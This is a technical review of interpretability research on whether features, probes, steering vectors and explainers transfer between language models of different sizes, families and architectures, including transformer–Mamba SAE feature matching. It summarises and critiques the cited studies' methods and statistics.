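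The researchers also studied one attention deactivation feature. Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, often attend to the first token when their function isn't needed, and this feature pushes a head into that state. Removing the converted feature from the input of a head in GPT-2 medium reduced that head's attention to the first token, as it had in GPT-2 small. But removing it increased another head's attention to the first token in medium, which the researchers describe as somewhat mysterious. Medium has more than 200 heads after the feature's layer, so a search could find both increases and decreases by chance. Repeating the search with random directions in place of the feature would show how often that happens.

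### What the results say about universality

Chen and colleagues read their results as support for weak universality, meaning that the two models share many features. In the final abstract, they call the representation spaces of small and large models "highly similar". The German and Spanish vectors are the best evidence for this, because each shows that a particular feature works in the other model. The average fit is less convincing, because both models process the same current token, which lets a map fit well even between unrelated models, as noted in *Linear operators between language model families*, an individual researcher's code repository.

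The Greek example shows that the maps can miss features that both models have. The unexplained variance of 0.39 to 0.52 and the failed semantic features therefore set no upper limit on how much the models share, and they don't rule out strong universality.

A bigger problem is how far the positive results generalise. The models in each pair share a tokenizer, a design and much or all of their training data, and their developers trained them in similar ways. Any of these could explain the similarity, and we can't tell which from experiments that change none of them. The results therefore support weak universality across sizes within a family, and Chen and colleagues suggest testing other families next. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a small first project by a newcomer to the field, gives some reason to expect weaker results across families. It reports that,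 for models of roughly one to three billion parameters, activations are four to nine times as similar within a family as between families.

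## Moving probes, steering vectors and explainers across model families

Models from different families usually differ in tokenizer, training data and width, so a map between them will probably fit less well than one between two sizes of Gemma 2. It is also more likely to stretch some directions and shrink others, which makes a probe and a steering vector that point the same way in one model point different ways in the other.

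### One pair of maps, two rules

Write activations as rows, and suppose a researcher has fitted a forward map from model A to model B and a reverse map from B to A:

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b, \qquad h_A \approx h_B Q + c.$$

A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, the difference between the activation after steering and the activation before it. Mapping both activations into B and subtracting gives

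$$(h_A + \delta)P + b - (h_A P + b) = \delta P.$$

The offset $b$ cancels, and the steering vector simply passes through the forward map.

A probe is a rule for reading an activation. Its weights form a column $w$, and its score is $h_A w$. Model B produces no $h_A$, so the researcher has to estimate one from $h_B$ with the reverse map:

$$h_A w \approx (h_B Q + c)\,w = h_B (Qw) + cw.$$

The new weights are $Qw$. The constant $cw$ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change their order. If we write the probe as a row, as we do with a steering vector, it becomes $w^\top Q^\top$, so we move a probe by multiplying it by the transpose of the reverse map. Chen and colleagues used the same two rules within model families.

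Suppose $P$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1/2, so $Q$ has entries 1/2 and 2, and the direction (1, 1) serves as both probe and steering vector in A. In B, the steering vector becomes (2, 0.5) and the probe becomes (0.5, 2). The cosine between them is $2/4.25$, or about 0.47.

Converting a probe with the rule for activations changes its scores. In A, the probe (1, 1) gives the activation $(a_1, a_2)$ a score of $a_1 + a_2$. The corresponding activation in B is $(2a_1, a_2/2)$, and the correctly converted probe, (0.5, 2), gives it the same score. Converting the probe as if it were an activation produces (2, 0.5) instead, which gives a score of $4a_1 + a_2/4$ and so weights $a_1$ 16 times as heavily as $a_2$.

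For a pure rotation, both rules give the same vector, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose and so $Q^\top = P$. The quarter turn from the earlier example sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1) under both rules.

### Testing the rules between three families

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The study fitted ridge maps between the models, in every direction, on 12,800 Wikipedia passages that were not labelled for the concepts under study. It recorded only the last token of each passage to avoid the problem of different tokenizers.

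They studied two main concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. For each, they computed the average activation on texts that have the property and subtracted the average on texts that lack it. This mean difference, $\Delta\mu$, is a common choice of steering vector. A good probe also has to allow for how much activations vary among texts with the same label, so they considered a whole family of directions:

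$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which texts with the same label differ widely, because those directions add noise to the score. As $\lambda$ grows, this adjustment weakens and $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference.

Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. To compare steering vectors, Sadeghi and Becker scaled them to cause the same average change in next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. With this scaling, a direction close to the best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. Gemma's mean difference steered the model even though it was a poor probe, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60. Sadeghi and Becker therefore transferred two vectors between models, a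 $w_\lambda$ chosen for probing and a mean difference for steering.

The next table scores each transferred vector relative to the receiving model's own, which would score 1. For probes, the score is the share of the AUC above 0.5 that remains, and for steering vectors, the share of the effect.

| Transferred vector | Correct rule | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probes into Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
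| Probes into Llama or Qwen | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Steering vectors out of Gemma | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Steering vectors out of Llama or Qwen | 0.44 to 0.93 | 0.21 to 0.85 |

The correct rule did better in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was largest in those involving Gemma. Gemma's activations probably vary enormously along a few directions that have little to do with either concept. A map into Gemma has to reproduce that variation, so it stretches vectors towards those directions. This stretching is correct for a displacement, but a probe stretched the same way would mostly measure the irrelevant variation. Between Llama and Qwen, the wrong rule sometimes did almost as well, which suggests the map between them is closer to a rotation.

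Sadeghi and Becker also tried moving the probes with an orthogonal Procrustes map. It did about as well as the ridge maps in ten of the twelve cases and worse in the two where they moved a sentiment probe into Gemma. They didn't test it on steering vectors.

With the correct rules, probes kept a larger share of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases. This comparison favors the probes because AUC changes little near its maximum. If a model's own probe scores 0.97 and a transferred one scores 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 85% of the AUC above chance but only about 68% of the distance between the two groups, measured in standard deviations. On that scale, probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases. By the thresholds the researchers set in advance, nine cases were inconclusive. The 12 cases also involve only three models, so unusual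 behavior in one model affects many of them.

Results for a third concept, whether the model will fail to answer a trivia question correctly, support the same tendency. The models' own probes scored further from perfect here, and transferred probes kept 82% to 92% of the separation between groups. Transferred steering vectors had 30% to 79% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, measured by how often the model switched from an uncertain wrong answer to declining to answer.

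Probes may transfer more easily because they only need B's activations to contain the information in a linearly recoverable form, whether or not B uses it, whereas a steering vector has to point in a direction that B's later layers respond to. But some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance on held-out Wikipedia text and only 13% to 47% on the texts about the concepts.

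### How much a map depends on its training text

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, found a far larger drop when they moved a map from one kind of text to another. They paired five "teacher" models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with four smaller "students", and 17 of the 20 pairs combine models from different families. The texts were questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). For each pair, they fitted a ridge map on 200 questions of one kind and tested it on 100 of each kind. The table shows the average explained variance, with two controls.

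| Map | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, fitted on TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| Ridge, fitted on GSM8K | −1.73 | 0.26 |
| Ridge, fitted on shuffled pairs of the tested kind | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Rotation, fitted on the tested kind | −0.56 | −1.29 |

The collapse occurred in all 20 pairs. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces. This doesn't follow from the scores, because a map can correctly predict how activations differ between arithmetic problems and still score far below zero if all its predictions are shifted by the same amount. For example, if the tested activations have a standard deviation of 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the error in the mean alone subtracts 4 from the score. Refitting only the map's offset on a few arithmetic problems would show how much of the collapse comes from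 this shift.

The small training set is another possible cause. With 200 questions, a regression can learn to map at most 200 directions in the teacher's activation space, which has several thousand dimensions. Arithmetic problems may differ mainly along directions it didn't learn. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 64 times as many texts, and their accuracy fell on new kinds of text but stayed above zero. Greek steering vectors transferred badly between Gemma models when the map was fitted on mostly English text, which may be a milder case of the same problem.

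Armstrong and colleagues also take the failed rotation as evidence that models from different families are not related by a rotation. This is a harsh test, because a rotation has to pass on all of the teacher's variation, including what the student doesn't share, while ridge regression can limit its error by predicting values close to the mean. If the two sets of activations have equal variance and a correlation of $r$ after rotation, the explained variance is $2r - 1$, which is negative whenever $r$ is below one half. A rotation can therefore score below zero and still map many directions roughly correctly, which is all that a probe or a steering vector needs.

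The researchers then used the maps to correct the students' answers. They took questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student did not, and replaced the student's activation with a mixture of its own and the teacher's:

$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,\hat h_{\text{teacher}},$$

where $\hat h_{\text{teacher}}$ is the mapped activation, rescaled to the student's usual length. The best setting for each pair corrected an average of 25% of these answers on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

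These rates are hard to interpret. Each is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, so some of it is luck. The set also contains only questions the student had got wrong, so the rate doesn't count any correct answers that the intervention would spoil. And disturbing a model at random can correct an answer. In Sadeghi and Becker's trivia experiment, a random vector corrected 6% to 9% of wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly in at least one of five other attempts.

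On GSM8K, the correction rate peaked at an $\alpha$ of 0.25 in nearly every configuration and fell to zero once $\alpha$ reached 0.8. If the mapped activation contained the teacher's solution in a form the student could use, a larger share of it should not eliminate the effect. How well a map fitted was also almost uncorrelated with how many answers it corrected (−0.07). Repeating the experiment with maps fitted on shuffled pairs would show how much of the 25% depends on the teacher.

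### Anchor prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compare models without fitting a regression. They run the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through every model. The anchors come from 15 standard tests of areas such as knowledge, reasoning and safety.

Let $a_i$ be a model's activation at the end of anchor $i$, after subtracting the average over all the anchors and scaling the result to length one. A direction $v$ of length one then becomes a list of 300 numbers,

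$$s_i = v \cdot a_i,$$

each of which is the cosine between the direction and one anchor. The list has the same length whatever the model's width, and entry 17 refers to the same prompt in every model. To move a direction into a new model B, Kim and Han average the lists from several source models and add up B's own anchor activations in those proportions:

$$v_B = \sum_i s_i\, a_i^B.$$

This is still a linear map. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the anchor activations of a single source model and of B, it turns $v$ into $vX^\top Y$. Orthogonal Procrustes starts from the same matrix, $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, and discards $S$ to leave a rotation. Kim and Han's method keeps $S$, which gives more weight to directions that vary strongly across the anchors in both models, so a concept that is barely represented in the anchors will transfer weakly.

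They tested ten behaviours, including refusal, sentiment, sycophancy and mathematics, in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2. For each behaviour, they subtracted a model's mean activation on 100 prompts that don't show it from its mean activation on 100 that do. Among the first four families, the lists for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79. Gemma's averaged only 0.19 with the others, and its directions for factual and scientific questions pointed slightly the opposite way. The researchers chose each model's layer to maximise this similarity, so 0.79 is optimistic.

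They also trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of some models and applied them to a model left out of training. For the four similar families, the classifiers picked the right behaviour from ten options 83% of the time, and the average AUC for telling positive from negative prompts was 0.95. For Gemma, the figures were 16% and 0.74. Using the same relative depth in every model gave similar results from the halfway point onwards, but early layers did worse. At one eighth of the depth, ten-way accuracy averaged 55% over all five families, compared with 74% at five eighths.

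Some of the easier distinctions may have little to do with behaviour. For toxicity, the positive examples are online comments and the negative ones are news articles. For factuality, the contrast is between a knowledge test and an opinion survey. A classifier can separate these by format or topic, and the AUC for both was 1.00. When both sides came from one dataset, the AUC was lower, at 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for emotion.

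The steering results are also weaker than the headline figures suggest, because Kim and Han report the change between a strength of −5 and a strength of +5, which includes the effect of pushing the model away from the behaviour. The next table separates the effects of pushing towards and away from the behaviour for Mistral, using directions from the other four families. The first three rows show the share of answers that an automatic safety classifier judged safe, which the researchers count as refusals. The last row shows how positive the generated text was, on a scale from 0 to 1.

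| Prompts | Strength −5 | No steering | Strength +5 | Mistral's own vector, +5 | Random vector, +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| XSTest | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Film reviews | 0.495 | 0.662 | 0.725 | 0.894 | 0.681 |

The transferred vector produces its clearest gain on JailbreakBench, raising the share of safe answers from 33% to 65%. But a random vector raises it to 47%, and garbled text could also be counted as safe. On sentiment, the transferred vector moves the score by 0.06 in the intended direction, compared with 0.23 for Mistral's own vector. Steering for mathematics fails because any strong steering, even with a random vector, ruins the model's arithmetic. The anchors preserve enough information to recognise a behaviour in most of these families, but they give only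 partial control over it.

### Emotions in text and images

All the maps so far came from text. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted theirs on pictures. They used three vision-language models, which answer questions about images: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral 3, each with about eight billion parameters. The emotions they studied were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

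Each emotion's vector began as a model's average activation over faces or stories that express the emotion, minus the average over all six emotions. The main directions in which neutral material varies were then removed, and the result was scaled to length one. Each test showed the model a face, added the vector at every image position, scaled to half the length of a typical activation, and measured the log-probability of each emotion word.

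Before any mapping, the cosines between matching emotion vectors in Ministral and Qwen3-VL were near zero. Xing and colleagues ran both models on 3,000 ImageNet photographs and fitted a rotation to the paired activations, without using emotion labels or vectors. This raised the average cosine between matching emotion vectors derived from faces to 0.47. A rotation fitted on 3,000 neutral faces instead raised it to 0.70, which is further evidence that a map works best on material similar to what it was fitted on.

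The mapped vectors also worked as steering vectors. Qwen3-VL's own vectors raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96 on average. Ministral's vectors raised it by 4.11 when mapped with the rotation fitted on faces and by 3.33 with the one fitted on ImageNet, so a rotation learned from ordinary photographs preserved about two-thirds of the effect. With either rotation, the mapped vectors also made the other emotions less likely. Unmapped Ministral vectors and random vectors of the same length had almost no selective effect in Qwen3-VL. These results fit with Murphy and Brostow's transfer of object words into Qwen3-VL using J-lens vectors.

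In another test, Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation directly on five pairs of emotion vectors and used it to predict the sixth. For Ministral and Qwen3-VL, the average cosine was 0.31. This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result because the six vectors are differences from a shared average. Before rescaling, they add up to zero, so any five nearly determine the sixth.

Xing and colleagues derived emotion vectors from stories, mapped them from one model to another with the rotations fitted on images, and used them to change how the receiving model interpreted faces. Between Ministral and the other two models, the mapped vectors had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the receiving model's own image-derived vectors, but adding them still made the intended emotion more likely and subtracting them made it less likely. The mismatch partly exists within each model, where story and image vectors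 for the same emotion had cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 and steered about equally well.

### Why a vector with a low cosine can still steer

To a first approximation, adding a vector $\delta$ changes an output by $\delta \cdot g$, where $g$ measures how strongly that output responds to each coordinate. Only the part of $\delta$ along $g$ affects the output. The cosine between two steering vectors compares the whole vectors, including the parts that don't affect the output.

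For example, suppose a model has three coordinates and the output responds only to the first, so $g = (1, 0, 0)$. Let the model's own steering vector be (0.3, 0.954, 0) and the transferred one (0.3, 0, 0.954). Both have length one and change the output by 0.3, but their cosine is only 0.09. The vector (0, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0.95 with the model's own vector but no effect on the output. The cosine with the model's own vector therefore doesn't show whether a transfer succeeded.

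Vectors computed from averages often contain such inactive parts. An emotion vector derived from stories may partly reflect narrative style, and one derived from faces may partly reflect how the photographs were taken. The two vectors can share the component that the model uses to name an emotion and differ in almost everything else.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.2 is higher than it looks. Even if the baseline for activations is somewhat higher, the emotion vectors probably share a real component.

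Sadeghi and Becker found more extreme cases when they moved sentiment vectors into Gemma from Llama and Qwen. The transferred vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no better than vectors computed from shuffled labels, but they had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own vector. Gemma's vector was a poor reference because most of its length lay in directions that carry no information about sentiment. When the researchers adjusted the vectors on both sides for the variation within each class, the cosines rose to 0.50 and 0.64.

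A steering test avoids these problems, but equal effects don't show that two models represent a concept in the same way, because two vectors can produce the same answer through different computations in the later layers.

### Reading one model with another model's explainer

Probes and steering vectors each deal with one chosen property. Some newer tools describe a whole activation in ordinary language. They are expensive to train, so researchers would like to reuse them across models too.

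A natural-language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and generates a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor takes only those paragraphs as input and produces an estimate of the activation. After a first stage of training on written summaries, the verbaliser is rewarded when the estimate is close to the original activation. The paragraphs serve the same purpose as the list of active entries in an SAE, but use English instead of a learned dictionary. Because the reward is for reconstruction, not factual accuracy, the paragraphs can still include false details.

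In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained one of these on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. On ordinary web and chat text, the reconstructions explained 63.2% of the variance in the activations, after scaling each activation to length one. On the model's own written reasoning, they explained only 30.4%. One explanation correctly described the model as having just found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence that isn't in the reasoning.

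Vitenko fitted two affine maps to read larger Qwen3 models, one from the large model's activations to the small model's and one in the opposite direction. The first map converts a large-model activation into a small-model activation, which is turned into text and then back into a small-model activation. The second map then converts the result into a large-model activation. The explained variance after the full process was 0.334 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.386 for the 30-billion-parameter one. Using the two maps without the text step gave 0.584 and 0.686.

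Multiplying these last two figures by 0.632, the autoencoder's score on its own model, gives 0.37 and 0.43. Shares of variance don't strictly multiply, but the measured values are only a little lower than these products. The autoencoder seems to work nearly as well on mapped activations as on its own model's, and most of the loss is expected from combining two imperfect steps.

A good reconstruction may still reveal little about the larger model, because both models read the same text and much of any activation encodes that text. Vitenko looked at about 960 paragraph breaks in written reasoning where the small and large models differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work. If the explanations reflect the large model's state, they should mention doubt more often where that model is more likely to start doubting. They did, but the rank correlations were only 0.07 to 0.19, so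 the borrowed explainer mostly describes the text the model is reading.

Moving a single steering direction worked much better. Vitenko took 35 points in one piece of reasoning, each just before the small model produced self-doubting text, and used the verbaliser to explain the activation at each point. The last paragraph of each explanation predicted what would come next, and he replaced it with a prediction that the solution continues. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and he used the average difference between them as the steering direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks made the small model's answers to 400 mathematics problems 30% shorter.

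After passing through the upward map, the same direction shortened the answers of models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters by 32%, 30% and 35%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Vitenko tuned the strength separately for each model. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers slightly longer. In the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, the transferred direction shortened answers more than a direction computed from the larger model's own activations.

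The drawbacks also transferred. On competition problems, steering reduced the small model's accuracy by 7.0 percentage points and the larger models' accuracy by 3.2 to 5.6 points, possibly because harder problems need more of the checks that steering removes. All of these models belong to the Qwen3 family and share a tokenizer, so Vitenko's results provide no evidence about transfer to other families.

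One informal experiment, posted on a forum by a self-described non-expert, transferred features between model families. It covered 45 features and one pair of models. The poster took SAE feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B, moved them into Gemma 3 27B using a map fitted by ridge regression on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, and had a verbaliser trained on Gemma describe them. For comparison, a verbaliser trained on Qwen described the original directions.

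A text-similarity model compared the two sets of descriptions. On average, the cosine similarity between two descriptions of the same feature was 0.16 higher than between descriptions of different features. The gap rose to 0.21 when the poster mixed in an average Gemma activation to make the input look more natural. The descriptions usually agreed on the general subject, but the details could differ. Gemma described a Qwen feature labelled "food and recipes" as being about preparing mushrooms, and someone who saw only that description would have had no reason to doubt it.

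## Matching features between transformers and state-space models

Nearly all the language models discussed so far are transformers, which attend to earlier text. Mamba instead compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state, so comparing it with a transformer helps show whether features depend on the architecture. Researchers have done this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model, running both models on the same text, and pairing the features that are active in the same places. This method doesn't require fitting a map.

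### Correlation and overlap

The models must share a tokenizer so that their positions line up. Let $a_t$ be the response of a feature in model A at token $t$, and $b_t$ the response of a feature in model B. The Pearson correlation over all tokens is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average responses. The Jaccard overlap ignores the strength of the responses. If $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the sets of tokens on which each feature is active, then

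$$J = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}.$$

Correlation subtracts each feature's mean activation, so two unrelated features score about zero however often they are active. Jaccard overlap has no such correction, so if unrelated features are active on fractions $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, their expected overlap is roughly $pq/(p+q-pq)$, which is large when both are active often.

Jaccard overlap, $J$, can be higher for two unrelated features than for two that are probably related. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, if two unrelated features are each active on 600, both will be active on about 360 by chance and at least one on about 840, so $J$ is 0.43 while $r$ is zero. If two rare features are each active on 10 tokens, with 4 in common, they are probably related, because chance would give them almost no tokens in common. Their $r$ is 0.39, but their $J$ is only 4/16, or 0.25.

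With either measure, researchers keep the best match out of many thousands of candidates, so a fair baseline requires repeating the whole search on features that should not match.

### Separating architecture from noise

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model. Both have a width of 768, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they then searched the almost 590,000 features in the Mamba SAEs for the one that correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

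The average best correlation was 0.681. A perfect score of 1 isn't realistic, because SAE training and model training both involve chance. To estimate the effect of each, Wang and colleagues repeated the search twice, once in a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model and once in the SAEs of a Pythia model trained from another seed. The table gives the average best correlation for the main experiment and some variations.

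| Setting | Mamba | Another Pythia | Same Pythia, other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Tested on computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main experiment, retraining only the SAEs puts the average 0.19 below a perfect match. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by a further 0.04. The architecture seems to matter less than the randomness in training an SAE. The 0.04 may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because the search in Mamba covered twice as many layers as the search in the other Pythia model, which made finding a good match more likely.

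As a lower baseline, Wang and colleagues searched a random SAE with the same number of entries and the same sparsity. They estimated less than a 1% chance that its average would exceed 0.196. They also tried matching individual neurons instead of SAE features, which gave an average of 0.291, compared with 0.078 by chance.

The averages are not the percentage of features that two models share. When Wang and colleagues reversed the search and looked for the Pythia feature that best matched each Mamba feature, the average rose to 0.74, higher than the 0.71 to 0.72 between the two Pythia models. Mamba is unlikely to resemble Pythia more than another Pythia model does. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher average to simple features, which match more easily and appear in more of Mamba's layers.

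The comparison also included RWKV-169M, a recurrent model with some transformer-like parts. Its features had average best correlations of only 0.49 with Pythia's and 0.55 with Mamba's. Since RWKV's features matched poorly with both models' features, its SAEs may have been worse than theirs, so these scores don't show that its design produces unusual features.

### Simple features match best

More than a quarter of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95. The features with correlations near 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models receive that token as input, so these matches are weak evidence that the models have learned the same concepts. The random SAE doesn't rule out matches that come only from this shared input, because random directions rarely isolate one token. A stricter baseline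 would be an SAE trained on a Mamba model with random weights.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from the ten text samples that activated it most, on a scale from a single token to a theme that links varied contexts. More complex features had lower correlations, both with Mamba and with the other Pythia. Two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. For instance, the best Mamba match for a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual work was a feature for long words about books, videos and events, and their correlation was below 0.4. Most features whose best correlation was below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. GPT-4o's ratings are a rough guide to complexity, because they explained only 29% of the variance in human ratings.

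To remove the effect of feature complexity, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia feature's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the other Pythia model. A complex feature should score low in both, so the difference should mostly reflect the architecture. For over 60% of the features, the difference was smaller than 0.05, and 90% fell between −0.23 and 0.07.

If the excluded 10% is split evenly between the two ends, about 15,000 of Pythia's 295,000 features have a match in Mamba that is at least 0.23 worse than their match in the other Pythia. Some of these may be features that only a transformer learns. But Wang and colleagues could not identify any architecture-specific feature, because a low correlation can also mean that two features respond to the same theme with different emphasis. They warn that crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several models, could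 misclassify such pairs as features that only one model has.

Matched features also tend to occur at the same relative depth. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia most often matches one near layer $2l$ of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

### Induction, one position late

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two architectures perform induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. Transformers typically do this with two attention heads. At B's position, the first head records that the previous token was A. When A appears again, the second head finds that position and copies B into the prediction.

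Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer first combines the current position with the previous three in a short convolution, then uses the result to update its state. If $x_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$, after a linear projection, then

$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3})\big), \qquad h_i = F_a(c_i)\,h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i).$$

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. $F_a$ controls how much of the old state $h_{i-1}$ remains, and $F_b$ determines what the layer adds.

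The researchers used path patching to find where Mamba stores the pair. They ran the model on a sequence of the form A, B, …, A and on a copy in which another token replaced B. They then inserted one internal value from the second run into the first, let the change reach the output only along chosen paths, and measured how far the score for B fell. They did this in three steps, each with gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences of A.

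1. They replaced the state of one layer just before the second A. In layer 17, this lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, of at most 2 points, and most other layers had almost none.
2. They replaced $c_i$, which updates layer 17's state, at one position at a time. Replacing it at the position after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at B itself had no effect.
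3. They replaced the convolution's inputs. Changing the input from B lowered the score by 9 to 15 points, and changing the input from A, using a run with a different first token, lowered it by 8 to 11.

Layer 17 therefore combines A and B at the position after B and stores them in its state. When A returns, the model retrieves B from that state. Wang and colleagues conclude that both architectures use the same algorithm, which stores B together with the token before it and looks it up later. They call Mamba's one-token delay the "off-by-one" motif. Mamba's design doesn't require this delay, since the convolution already has access to both tokens at B's position, and the researchers don't know why it arises. In an early test on sentences with two names, they found that information about each name also entered the state one token late.

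A delay like this could hide matches between features. If a Mamba feature activated one token later than its Pythia counterpart, comparing the two at the same positions would show little correlation. The delay that Wang and colleagues found is in the state, so it may not appear in the residual stream, where they trained the SAEs. Repeating the search with Mamba's responses shifted by one token would test whether it hides matches there.

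### What the 99.98% figure measures

Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reported much closer agreement between Mamba-130m and the smaller Pythia-70m. They trained an SAE with 12,288 entries on a middle layer of Mamba and used a public SAE with 32,768 entries for a middle layer of Pythia. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, counted a feature as active whenever its response was above zero, and matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard overlap. They describe 99.98% of the Mamba features as strongly aligned and conclude that the models have "virtually identical latent geometries" for these features.

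The 99.98% figure means that 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features had a best overlap above 0.35. The best overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues set their thresholds after seeing this range, so "aligned" means near the top of the observed scores, not near 1. Even at an overlap of 0.412, if two features are active equally often, about 42% of each one's activations occur without the other.

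Nagaraj and colleagues ran no null comparison, which they acknowledge and leave to future work. Without one, we can't tell whether 0.35 is above chance. The overlap expected by chance depends on how often the features are active, which they don't report. Two unrelated features overlap by 0.35 if each is active on 52% of tokens, and by 0.41 if each is active on 58%. A single Pythia feature that is always active could also produce an overlap this high, because its overlap with any Mamba feature equals the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. But if the features are active on 1% of tokens or fewer, as is common for SAEs, an unrelated pair would overlap by about 0.005 or less, and 0.35 would indicate a real but moderate match.

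The narrow range of scores makes the second possibility less likely. Sparse dictionaries usually include some features that are almost never active, which should overlap with nothing, and some for single tokens, which should overlap almost completely. Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches between similar models. Nagaraj and colleagues found none, so their features may be active very often, or something may have gone wrong in the processing.

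They suggest estimating chance overlap from random pairs of features, but this would set the baseline too low, because each reported score is the best of 32,768. A better test would shift Pythia's responses by several thousand tokens and repeat the full search, which would keep each feature's frequency the same but break its correspondence with the text. Until someone does this, the 99.98% figure doesn't support the conclusion that the two models share nearly all their features. Jaccard overlap also doesn't measure the features' directions, so it couldn't establish that the two models have identical geometry.

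Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the three features below 0.35. One responded most strongly to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles and another to separators in web addresses. The third responded to several unrelated things, including slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and times in tables, while its closest match in Pythia responded most strongly to line breaks after such times. The researchers hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. They acknowledge that a small dictionary could also merge features, and Mamba's had fewer than half as many entries as Pythia's.

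### Comparing whole feature spaces

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features are also arranged the same way relative to one another. They studied only transformers, so the results don't directly apply to Mamba, but the same method would work for any two models with a common tokenizer.

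They first paired each feature with its most correlated partner in the other model. They removed pairs that responded strongly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining features using the canonical correlation score SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). For RSA, they computed the distance between every two directions within each model,

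$$D_{ij} = \lVert d_i - d_j\rVert,$$

and calculated the rank correlation between the two models' tables of distances.

The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Middle layers generally had the highest scores, and the first layer never scored significantly better than random pairing. The SVCCA score between two Llama models at layer 25 was 0.30, with only 7% of the features kept.

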